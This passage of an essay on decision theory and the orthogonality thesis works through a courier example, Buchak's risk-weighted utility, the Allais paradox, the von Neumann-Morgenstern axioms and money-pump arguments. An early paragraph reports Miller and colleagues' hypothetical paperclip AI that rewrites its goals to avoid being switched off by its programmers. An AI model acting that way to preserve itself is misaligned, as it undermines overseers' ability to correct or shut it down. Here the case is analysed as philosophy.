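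This reply is weaker than the one about Tuesdays, because a moral realist may deny that grasping moral facts takes a special faculty. If an agent can discover moral facts the way it discovers facts about physics or psychology, then it would eventually find them as it got better at learning about the world. If those facts also motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of great intelligence and bad goals would be impossible. Defining intelligence as skill at finding means to an end doesn't block this argument, because that skill includes finding out what the world is like. Bostrom's answer therefore depends on whether moral facts exist, whether they motivate by themselves, and whether an agent could avoid learning them while learning nearly everything else.

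Other critics accept that an intelligent agent could start with any goal but doubt that it would keep that goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a system that values only paperclips and realizes that its programmers are likely to switch it off. Promising to look after their interests would not help, because they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips, and lets them see the change. This is the best choice by its original utility function, because it will make more paperclips running with mixed goals than switched off.

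Miller and colleagues distinguish two forms of the thesis. The strong form says that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment, while the weak form requires only that each pair be compatible in *some* environment. They offer their example as a counterexample to the strong form alone. It works only if other agents can affect the system and at least partly observe its goals, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to a system far more powerful than anything around it. Bostrom himself had listed winning others' trust as a reason for an agent to change its goals. The example also conflicts with the assumption in Tarsney's framework that utilities stay fixed. The system chooses to change its goals by maximizing expected utility, but no single utility function describes its choices both before and after the change.

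*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on biological grounds to separating intelligence from goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and concludes that scenarios in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic. This is a reasonable account of animals, and Bostrom also expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring. But he denies that the same holds for artificial minds, which need not have evolved. Even if intelligence and certain values arose together in animals, another kind of mind might have intelligence without those values.

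The argument may have more force as a claim about which goals are likely. Gallow's version of the orthogonality thesis is stronger than Bostrom's definition. It holds that we can infer nothing about what an agent wants from knowing that it is intelligent. Gallow raises two doubts about how the thesis applies to real systems, then sets them aside. A machine might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. And a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want.

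## What the rule forbids when the ranking is held fixed

Expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, but so are many other rules. To see what this rule adds, we can hold the courier's goals fixed and change only how it chooses. The courier has the same three strategies as before, with the same probabilities, but delivery tomorrow is now nearly as good as delivery today: u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.9 and u(C) = 0.

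An expected utility maximizer sends the van out and has it turn back if it meets a flood, because Go-Return is worth 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.943, against 0.90 for Wait and 0.82 for Go-Shortcut. A courier that follows *maximin* picks the strategy whose worst possible result is best. The worst result of waiting is late delivery, while both ways of going out might lose the parcel. This courier therefore waits, even if the chance of losing the parcel is one in a billion.

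The two couriers want the same things to the same degree, and they agree about the chance of a flood. They differ only in how they use those desires and beliefs to choose.

### Weighting chances by an attitude to risk

Maximin ignores how likely the worst result is. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a less extreme rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, which uses probabilities but lets an agent give bad possibilities extra weight. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she builds the rule from a different way of calculating ordinary expected utility.

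Go-Return can end in C, B or A, in order from worst to best. The courier is sure of getting at least C, which is worth 0. It has a 97 percent chance of doing better than that by at least 0.9, since it gets B or A with that probability. It has a 70 percent chance of gaining a further 0.1, by getting A. Adding up these steps gives the familiar figure:

0 + 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.943.

Buchak's rule changes only the weights on the steps. A *risk function* r converts each probability into a weight. It has to give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it can't fall as the probability rises. With r(p) = p², the weight on the first step drops from 0.97 to 0.9409 and the weight on the second from 0.70 to 0.49:

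0 + 0.9409 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 0.896.

Waiting gives B for certain, and the risk weighting leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so Wait is still worth 0.90. The risk-weighted courier therefore waits, by a narrow margin.

For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The general formula is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

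If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility maximization. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, only the guaranteed minimum counts, so the rule becomes maximin.

A risk function can also favor long shots. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that might fail (utility 1), do moderately well (4), do very well (6) or be a sensation (7). With the probabilities in the example, the start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer narrowly prefers it. Someone with r(p) = p² values it at only 3.10 and keeps the stable job, while someone with r(p) = √p values it at 4.88 and takes the start-up. All three assign the same utilities and probabilities to the outcomes.

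In Buchak's view, how much an agent wants each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it don't settle what to do. The agent must also decide how far to trade a guarantee of something decent for a chance of something excellent. She represents this decision, which she regards as neither a belief nor a desire, with a risk function. Expected utility theory, as she describes it, requires every agent to judge acts by their average utility. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this, but it is clearly a rule about means, and a courier's goals don't supply it.

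### One choice can't identify the rule

An observer who saw the courier wait could not tell that it was following an unusual rule, because an ordinary expected utility maximizer would also wait if its utility for delivery tomorrow were above about 0.959.

A second choice can rule out this explanation. Suppose the courier must choose between certain delivery tomorrow and a gamble that delivers the parcel today with probability 0.955 and loses it otherwise. The risk-weighted courier values the gamble at 0.955², or about 0.912, and certain delivery tomorrow at 0.90, so it takes the gamble. An expected utility maximizer would take the gamble only if its utility for B were at most 0.955, but it would have waited at the depot only if that utility were at least 0.959. No number meets both conditions, so no utility function on A, B and C fits both choices.

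In the courier's original tree, where delivery tomorrow had a utility of 0.7, the two rules agree. The risk-weighted courier values Go-Return at 0.806, above Wait at 0.70 and Go-Shortcut at 0.672, so its behavior on an ordinary evening would not look unusual.

### The Allais choices

The best-known pattern that no utility function fits comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. He asked people to make two hypothetical choices. Amounts vary between versions, but a common one offers first a choice between

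- $1 million for certain, and
- an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing;

and then a choice between

- an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing, and
- a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

According to Buchak, most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In the first, a 1 percent chance of getting nothing looks serious because the alternative is guaranteed. In the second, both options will probably pay nothing, so giving up one percentage point in the chance of winning looks like a good deal for a prize five times as large.

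Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million maximizes expected utility, with no tie, only if

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀,

and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice requires

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀,

and subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides leaves

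0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, even if people don't prefer more money to less. So no account of what a million dollars means to someone can reconcile the pair of choices with the rule. The puzzle doesn't depend on money either, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* sets it up with three prizes called Bad, OK and Good.

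With C, B and A in place of the Allais prizes, the risk-weighted courier with u(B) = 0.7 makes the Allais choices. It values the certain late delivery at 0.70 and the mixed gamble at about 0.689. In the second pair, it values the 11 percent chance of B at about 0.0085 and the 10 percent chance of A at 0.010. Buchak shows that her rule permits the Allais pattern only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is less than 1 − r(0.99). This means an extra percentage point of probability must count for more when it raises 99 percent to 100 than when it raises 10 percent to 11. For r(p) = p², the two differences are 0.0021 and 0.0199.

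Treating "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a fourth outcome would remove the contradiction. But that changes the goals being compared, so it doesn't help an agent that cares only about the money.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences among lotteries do fit some utility function. The first two of their four conditions, or *axioms*, are **completeness** and **transitivity**, which now apply to lotteries. That is a far stronger requirement than having a complete and transitive ranking of three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the other two in roughly this form, for all lotteries L, M and N:

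- **Continuity**: if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence**: it ranks L at least as high as M if and only if it ranks a mixture of L and N at least as high as a mixture of M and N in the same proportions, provided L and M have some positive weight.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks every lottery by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to the positive affine transformations identified in Denti's proof.

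Expected utility maximizers meet the conditions. They rank lotteries by a number, so their rankings are complete and transitive. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, expected utility is also linear in the probabilities, and therefore continuous. Independence follows from linearity too, because the shared lottery N adds the same amount to the expected utility of both mixtures.

The other direction takes more work. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, outlines it in three steps, which the courier's tree can illustrate.

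1. Find a best outcome and a worst one. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that they exist when there are finitely many outcomes. Here they are A and C.
2. For every other outcome, find the gamble between best and worst that is exactly as good. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because it implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always an improvement. As in Ramsey's method of measuring utility, the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the utility, here 0.9 for B.
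3. In any lottery, replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent to every replacement. Only A and C remain, and the probability of A is now the lottery's expected utility.

For Go-Return, the 27 percent chance of B becomes a 24.3 percent chance of A and a 2.7 percent chance of C. The whole strategy is then as good as a 94.3 percent chance of A. Waiting is as good as a 90 percent chance of A, so any agent that satisfies the axioms and has this utility for B must send the van out.

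The third step fails for the risk-weighted courier. The courier is indifferent between B and a gamble with about a 94.9 percent chance of A, since 0.949² is about 0.90. But replacing B with that gamble inside Go-Return raises the strategy's value from 0.896 to 0.914, so a replacement that is neutral on its own becomes an improvement within a larger lottery.

The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues against the axiom and compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate. Without independence, the other conditions still provide a numerical ranking of lotteries, but it need not be linear in the probabilities. The essay lists several families of theories that economists have built by weakening the axiom, including rank-dependent utility, which includes Buchak's rule.

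### Agents that break the axioms

Each axiom excludes agents whose goals we can easily understand. The agents below all rank A above B and B above C, as the original courier does.

A courier might value speed and security but have no rate of exchange between them. Its ranking of outcomes is clear, because delivery today is fast and secure, delivery tomorrow is only secure, and losing the parcel is neither. But it has no preference between Wait and Go-Return, which offers a 70 percent chance of a faster delivery and a 3 percent chance of loss. It is not indifferent either. If it were, any small improvement to one strategy would make it prefer that strategy, but it still has no preference when the chance of an open road rises from 70 to 71 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies the same test to someone torn between a military career and the priesthood, for whom a slightly higher army salary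 would not settle the choice.

This courier's preferences are *incomplete*. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. When the courier prefers one lottery to another, that lottery ranks higher under every function, and when it has no preference, the rankings differ between functions. Suppose there are two functions, which give B utilities of 0.3 and 0.98. Go-Shortcut ranks first under the first function, Wait ranks first under the second, and Go-Return ranks second under both.

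Decision theorists disagree about what such an agent may choose. Isaac Levi's rule allows only options that some member ranks first, which excludes Go-Return. Aumann's rule excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. Only one member prefers Go-Shortcut to Go-Return, and only the other prefers Wait to Go-Return, so Aumann's rule allows Go-Return. Under either rule, the courier could take the shortcut one evening and wait the next, in identical conditions. No single utility function that ranks A over B over C makes both choices best.

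Some would dispute that the courier's preferences have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the van always does something. The axiom rules anything out only if preferences are judgments that underlie choices.

Transitivity can fail in an agent that sensibly ignores small differences. Suppose a courier goes for the best chance of delivery today unless the risks of loss differ by more than five percentage points, in which case it takes the safer option. It has three routes:

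| Route | Today | Tomorrow | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Bold | 80% | 12% | 8% |

The agent prefers Moderate to Cautious and Bold to Moderate, because each step adds only four points of risk. But it prefers Cautious to Bold, because the difference in risk is then eight points. Its ranking of the routes is therefore cyclic, although its ranking of the final outcomes is not, and no assignment of expected utilities can reproduce a cyclic ranking.

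Now let C be a fatal accident, and consider a courier that won't risk one for speed. It minimizes the probability of C and considers the probability of A only to break ties. This courier satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. It prefers A to B, but it prefers B to every gamble between A and C that has any chance of C, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Its rule differs from maximin, which treats Go-Return and Go-Shortcut as equally bad, because the courier prefers Go-Return for its lower accident risk.

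Philosophers have defended theories of this kind as versions of the precautionary principle, for example in climate policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reason to doubt that many people follow such theories. Plenty of us would say that no chance of death is worth $10, but we would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A real van has some chance of an accident even on the safest road. If every option carries some risk, this courier will always choose the least risky one, even when the difference is one in a trillion, and its interest in prompt delivery will almost never affect its choice.

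The Allais chooser breaks independence. To see why, imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options. Without that column, the certain million is identical to the 11 percent chance of $1 million, and the mixed gamble is identical to the 10 percent chance of $5 million. An agent that satisfies independence must therefore choose the same way in both pairs. The Allais chooser lets the last column affect its decision because $1 million in that column makes a guaranteed payoff possible.

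Theories that permit the Allais choices can still differ on other cases. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and u(B) = 0.9, the courier is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 94.9 percent chance of A and a 5.1 percent chance of loss. A coin toss between B and the gamble is worth only about 0.877 to it, less than either option alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rival theory by Bottomley and Williamson that also permits the Allais choices, but under which an agent is never averse to tossing a coin between two equally good options.

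### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, used the word *satisficing* for taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Whether a satisficer departs from expected utility maximization depends on what it counts as good enough.

A courier might regard any delivery as satisfactory and maximize the chance of one. This changes its goals but not its rule, since it still maximizes expected utility, with A and B tied. Another courier might keep the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 but accept any strategy with an expected utility of at least 0.75. All three strategies meet that threshold, so the courier waits if it happens to consider Wait first. The rule forbids this because the courier could have chosen a better strategy just as easily.

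This second courier, a satisficer, can't be described as a maximizer that is indifferent among everything above its threshold, because its choices violate independence. The courier finds A and B both good enough. But if we combine each with a 20 percent chance of C, the mixture with A is worth 0.80 and meets the threshold, while the mixture with B is worth 0.72 and falls below it.

Satisficing is appealing in practice largely because looking for something better uses time or other resources. If comparing routes takes time the courier cares about, stopping early may maximize expected utility once the outcomes include the time spent. The rules differ most clearly when the courier already knows that Go-Return is better and waits anyway.

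### Caution inside the utility function

Expected utility maximizers can be cautious too. Buchak compares two people, Alice and Bob, who would each rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but dislikes leaving with nothing. To represent either as an expected utility maximizer, we have to say that the first $50 adds more utility than the second. This describes Alice correctly, but it misdescribes Bob if utility measures how strongly someone wants things.

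If utility only summarizes preferences, Bob's reasons don't matter so far, because the same function fits either reason. But a utility function fitted to Bob's caution about one gamble also implies how he will choose in others. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that these implications can be extreme. Suppose that, whatever her wealth, a person turns down a coin toss in which she would lose $100 or win $110. If she maximizes the expected utility of her wealth, and no extra dollar adds more utility than the one before, she must also turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $1,000, however much she could win.

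Because she refuses the small bet, the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. A dollar in the next $110 is therefore worth, on average, less than 10/11 as much as a dollar in the last $100. Each dollar is worth no more than the one before, so the value of a dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was with every $210 she gains. This holds at every level of wealth, so the declines compound. If an extra dollar is worth 1 now, no gain, however large, can be worth more than 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310. As she loses money, each dollar becomes more valuable at the same rate, so losing $1,680 lowers her utility by at least 2,401. She therefore refuses to risk $1,680 on a coin toss for any prize. Rabin's tighter calculation reduces the figure to $1,000.

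The result is strange even if the small refusal holds only at some levels of wealth. In another example Buchak reports, someone refuses to risk losing $100 to win $105 as long as her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If she has $340,000, the rule requires her to also refuse to risk losing $4,000 to win $635,670. Few people who would turn down the small bet would turn down the large one.

Some economists think Rabin's argument applies to only part of expected utility theory. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) cites Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem affects expected utility of *wealth* but not of *income*. An agent that assigns utilities to gains and losses can be cautious about small bets without its caution compounding as its wealth grows. However, this changes what counts as an outcome. The utility of having $340,000 can now depend on whether the agent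 got there by a loss or a gain, so the reply doesn't help an agent that cares only about its final wealth.

Buchak's rule can handle the first of Rabin's examples without changing the outcomes. Someone who values each dollar equally and uses r(p) = p² gives the better side of a coin toss a weight of only 0.25. She refuses to risk $100 to win $110, but she accepts a risk of $1,000 for any prize above $3,000. But *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to a broad range of theories that give up expected utility, so caution about small bets can have implausible consequences under those theories too.

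## Arguments that instrumental rationality requires the rule

An agent can know what it wants and how likely each outcome is, and still choose by maximin or by Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility rule, or have incomplete preferences. Anyone who calls such an agent instrumentally irrational has to show that it serves its own ends badly.

### The long run

The most familiar argument is based on repetition. If an agent faces the same gamble many times and the results are independent, its average payoff will very probably be close to the expected payoff. An agent that always takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff will therefore almost certainly finish with the higher total.

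This works for a courier with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 that adds up its utility over 1,000 evenings. Always choosing Go-Return gives an expected total of 889, compared with 820 for always choosing Go-Shortcut. The gap of 69 is about five times the standard deviation of the difference, so Go-Return will almost certainly have the higher total.

The long-run argument doesn't support either choice on a single evening, because nothing averages out. With u(B) = 0.9 and r(p) = p², the risk-weighted courier stays at the depot when it considers one evening alone. If it instead chooses one policy for 1,000 evenings and values the total, it goes out. Always waiting gives exactly 900, while always choosing Go-Return gives a total that will very probably lie between 930 and 955, a prospect that Buchak's rule values at about 940. The courier agrees with an expected utility maximizer about the series but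 not about the single evening, so facts about the series can't show which of them is right about the evening.

The argument also assumes that the value of a series is the sum of the values of its parts. Utility may not add up this way, even though money does. If a client cancels the contract after the thirtieth lost parcel, the thirtieth loss matters far more than the first.

When stakes compound, maximizing expected money can be a poor long-run policy. Suppose a gambler bets a whole fortune on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Each toss raises expected wealth by 5 percent. But one head and one tail multiply the fortune by 0.9, so after 50 of each, $100 has become about 52 cents. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse these tosses. Long-run considerations can support maximizing the expected value of some quantity,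 but the quantity depends on how the gambles combine, and it need not be what the agent cares about on one occasion.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond dispensed with repetition. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, argued from how an agent should behave across different decision trees. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, later restated the premises, which amount to these:

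- **Scope**: the agent has some acceptable choice at every choice node of every finite tree whose chance branches all have positive probability.
- **Subtrees**: at any choice node, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree from there were the whole problem.
- **Shape**: the lotteries that the agent's behavior may produce depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available, however the tree arranges them.

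Independence follows from these premises. Suppose the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M and faces a tree that starts with a chance node. With probability α it gets to choose between L and M, and otherwise it receives lottery N. By the subtree premise, it chooses L if it gets to choose, so its strategy for the whole tree yields a mixture of L and N. The only other pure strategy would yield the same mixture with M in place of L. By the shape premise, the agent must then also pick the mixture containing L in a direct choice between the two mixtures, as independence requires.

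Cyclic preferences fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If it is offered all three at once, it must find at least one acceptable, say X. Now suppose it faces a decision tree where it can either take Y immediately or move to a node that offers X and Z. It would choose Z over X at that node, so it can never end up with X, even though the tree contains the same three options. Whichever option the agent accepts when offered all three at once, some tree of this kind excludes it.

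*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) derives completeness partly from a definition. It counts one option as at least as good as another if the agent does not regard it as regrettable when only those two are available. At least one of any pair must pass this test, so every pair is ranked. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still end up with an option it would have rejected from the full set. The courier that was torn between speed and security preferred a 71 percent chance of an open road to a 70 percent chance, but had no preference between waiting and setting out at either chance. Offered all three options at once, it would reject only the 70 percent trip. But if it first chooses between taking the 71 percent trip and moving on to a choice between waiting and the 70 percent trip, it may move on and then take the 70 percent trip.

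Hammond's premises do not quite imply expected utility maximization, because they also permit the courier that minimizes the chance of a fatal accident and uses speed only to break ties. To exclude it, Hammond adds a version of the *continuity* axiom. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) acknowledges that dropping this condition would allow lexicographic preferences. An agent can consider only consequences and still violate continuity, so the axiom needs a separate defense.

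Hammond's 2022 paper restates the argument in terms of regret, using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who had noticed that his own preferences violated independence in Allais's example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference looks small. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such predictable regrets in every decision tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a corresponding condition for events without given probabilities.

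The comparison with the Allais choices is less decisive than it looks. The car is the same whether or not it has a radio, and its price gives the man no reason to value the radio more. But an Allais chooser thinks the other 89 tickets do affect her reasons, and calling her choice a mistake like Savage's assumes she is wrong.

The argument is weakest where it combines the subtree and shape premises. Hammond defends the subtree premise by pointing out that an agent decides what to do at a node only when it gets there, when only the rest of the tree remains. This is right about when the agent decides, but it doesn't settle whether a risk the agent has already survived may be one of its reasons.

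### A pump for cyclic preferences

Money pumps are meant to show that an agent's preferences leave it worse off by its own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets a strict standard: the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole decision problem in advance.

The traditional pump doesn't meet this standard. The courier from the earlier example ignored small differences in risk, and so preferred the Moderate route to the Cautious one, Bold to Moderate, and Cautious to Bold. Suppose it starts with Cautious and a dispatcher offers Moderate, then Bold, then a slightly worse version of Cautious, with a 59 percent chance of delivery today instead of 60. If the courier considers each offer in isolation, it accepts all three and ends up with a worse version of the route it started with.

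A courier that looks ahead avoids this loss. It predicts that if it reaches the last offer, it will trade Bold for the 59 percent version of Cautious. Accepting Bold therefore means ending up with that version, which it likes less than Moderate, so it accepts Moderate and refuses the next offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on agents who look ahead. The courier again starts with Cautious, but each offer now ends the series if it accepts:

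1. Take the 59 percent version of Cautious.
2. Otherwise, take Bold.
3. Otherwise, take Moderate or keep the original Cautious route.

At the last offer, the courier would take Moderate. It would therefore take Bold at the second offer, because it prefers Bold to Moderate. So at the first offer it is choosing between Bold and the 59 percent version of Cautious, and it takes Cautious. It could have had the 60 percent version by refusing every offer.

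Because acceptance ends the series, the argument needs only the modest assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally at nodes it could reach without a mistake. Some earlier pumps also required the agent to trust that it would choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

Gustafsson discusses a policy of *self-regulation*, suggested by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, under which the courier would refuse the first offer. An agent following this policy avoids, where possible, any option that may lead to a result it would reject if it compared all its plans directly. Ahmed points out that this keeps the agent from being exploited. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still rules out refusing, because a courier that refuses the first offer and then chooses by its preferences gets Bold, which it likes less than the offer it refused.

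The case against cyclic preferences is still strong, and the money pump is only part of it. When all three routes are available, the courier prefers another route to each one, so it has no best choice even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

### Gaps in preference

The money pump argument for completeness takes two steps. Suppose the torn courier starts with a trip that has a 71 percent chance of an open road. It has no preference between this trip and waiting, so it may give up the trip and wait. It also has no preference between waiting and a trip with a 70 percent chance, so it may then take that trip, which is worse than the one it gave up.

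An agent with gaps in its preferences is free to make these exchanges, but its preferences don't require it to. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option if it prefers one it has already turned down. After giving up the 71 percent trip, the courier refuses the 70 percent trip and waits. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference or to fill the gaps.

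One response appeals to what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the premise that whether an option at a node is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Thornley's policy violates this premise, since whether the courier may take the 70 percent trip depends on what it has already refused. But the premise looks much less compelling here than it does for an agent with a definite preference, because the courier's preferences don't settle the choice and it loses nothing by using its memory to settle it. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticizes the assumption more generally as very restrictive, though it doesn't defend cyclic preferences.

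It is a more serious objection that the policy doesn't prevent every avoidable loss. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices the courier will face. On heads, it chooses between certain delivery tomorrow (B) and a 90 percent chance of delivery today with a 10 percent chance of loss. On tails, it chooses between B and a gamble with even odds of delivery today and loss. With the two utility functions used earlier, which give B 0.3 and 0.98, it has no preference in either choice. It might therefore take B on heads and the gamble on tails:

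| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on heads, gamble on tails | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Gamble on heads, B on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Both utility functions favor the plan in the second row. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because the courier hasn't yet turned anything down when it chooses.

A stronger policy is for the courier to pick, at the start, a plan that no other plan beats under both functions, and then follow it. This never requires the courier to act against a preference. If a step were worse under both functions than another option at the same node, replacing it would produce a plan that beats the original under both functions, so the courier would not have picked the original. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid such losses without filling those gaps, as long as it can remember and follow a plan.

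Doubts about completeness also affect most of Gustafsson's other arguments. His money-pump argument against cyclic preferences does not rely on the other axioms, but his argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three.

### The Allais chooser in a tree

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018) describes a money pump for agents who violate independence. Its victim, Frieda, makes the Allais choices and cares only about money. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. If one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, Frieda learns this and chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 1.

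Before the draw, Frieda prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, so she wants to gamble if she gets the choice. But suppose she also knows that she will take the million once she can have it for certain. If someone offers to bind her to the gamble for a small fee, she pays. Whichever ticket comes up, she is poorer by the fee than if she had stayed unbound and chosen the gamble herself.

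Other agents with Allais preferences would gamble when the choice arrives, and they pay unnecessarily in a different decision tree. For example, the risk-weighted courier with u(B) = 0.7 values a 10-in-11 chance of A at about 0.826, more than B for certain. In the new tree, tickets 12 to 100 deliver B instead of nothing. In advance, the courier prefers B for certain to the mixed gamble, but it foresees that it will gamble if it gets the choice. It therefore pays to bind itself to B, which it could have had for free.

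Every Allais chooser is vulnerable to one of these trees, because she faces the same choice after the draw in both but has opposite preferences about it in advance. If she is indifferent after the draw, adding a small bonus to one option breaks the tie.

### A weaker result for continuity

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. The courier that puts avoiding a fatal accident (C) above everything else will accept delivery tomorrow instead of today to remove a one-in-a-million chance of C. It will accept the same delay to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance, or any smaller chance, so it makes a fixed sacrifice for a gain that can be arbitrarily close to nothing.

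This is not a sure loss, because the accident might have happened, however small the chance, and then the courier would have been glad it paid. An agent that considers an accident incomparably worse than delay can accept this description of its behavior. The argument makes continuity attractive for agents with ordinary concerns, but it doesn't show that violating continuity defeats an agent's own ends.

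### Predicting later choices or sticking to a plan

Frieda pays the fee because she practices *sophisticated choice*, planning around what she predicts she will do later. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the alternative, *resolute choice*. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the outset and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else.

Gallow illustrates the difference with a case called Pay for Ignorance. Sia wants only paperclips, and each is worth as much to her as the last. She first decides whether to hand over 90 paperclips, and then whether to hand over a single paperclip. An infallible predictor has already studied her program and awarded her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would hand over the single one. Unless she hands over the 90, she learns the prediction before her second decision.

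Gallow's Sia follows evidential decision theory, so she chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she doesn't know the prediction, she hands over the single paperclip, because doing so is evidence that she has received 100. If she knows the prediction, handing it over gives her no new evidence and leaves her with one fewer paperclip, so she keeps it.

A sophisticated Sia sees that if she learns the prediction, she won't hand over the one paperclip, and so will have received no award. She therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more, and finishes with 100 − 91 = 9. A resolute Sia refuses to give up the 90, learns that she has received the award, and hands over the one paperclip anyway, finishing with 99. Gallow adds that if Sia could bind her later self, she would behave exactly like the resolute Sia.

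Sia maximizes expected utility at each stage, yet her foresight leaves her with 90 fewer paperclips whatever the predictor predicted. So agents who follow the rule can also give something up to control their later choices. A defender of money pump arguments can answer that this case is unusual because the predictor's award depends on how Sia chooses. In Tarsney's decision trees, the probabilities are fixed in advance, and an expected utility maximizer who expects to keep the same utilities never needs to bind itself.

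Resolute choice threatens both Hammond's argument and the money pump for independence. A resolute Frieda plans to gamble, declines to pay the fee, and gambles if one of the eleven tickets comes up. She gets what she wanted in advance and loses nothing. She violates both Hammond's subtree premise and Gustafsson's decision-tree separability, because she would have taken the million if the choice after the draw had been her whole problem.

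Resolute choice has its own problems. Frieda must turn down a certain million that she now prefers because of what 89 tickets *would* have paid, although she knows that none of them came up. The economist Mark Machina, whom Thoma quotes, thinks such agents see a risk they bore and escaped as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. If past risks still matter, a resolute agent needs a principled way to decide how far back to look, because the draw may itself be one branch of a larger gamble that Frieda entered years ago.

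### Thoma's dilemma

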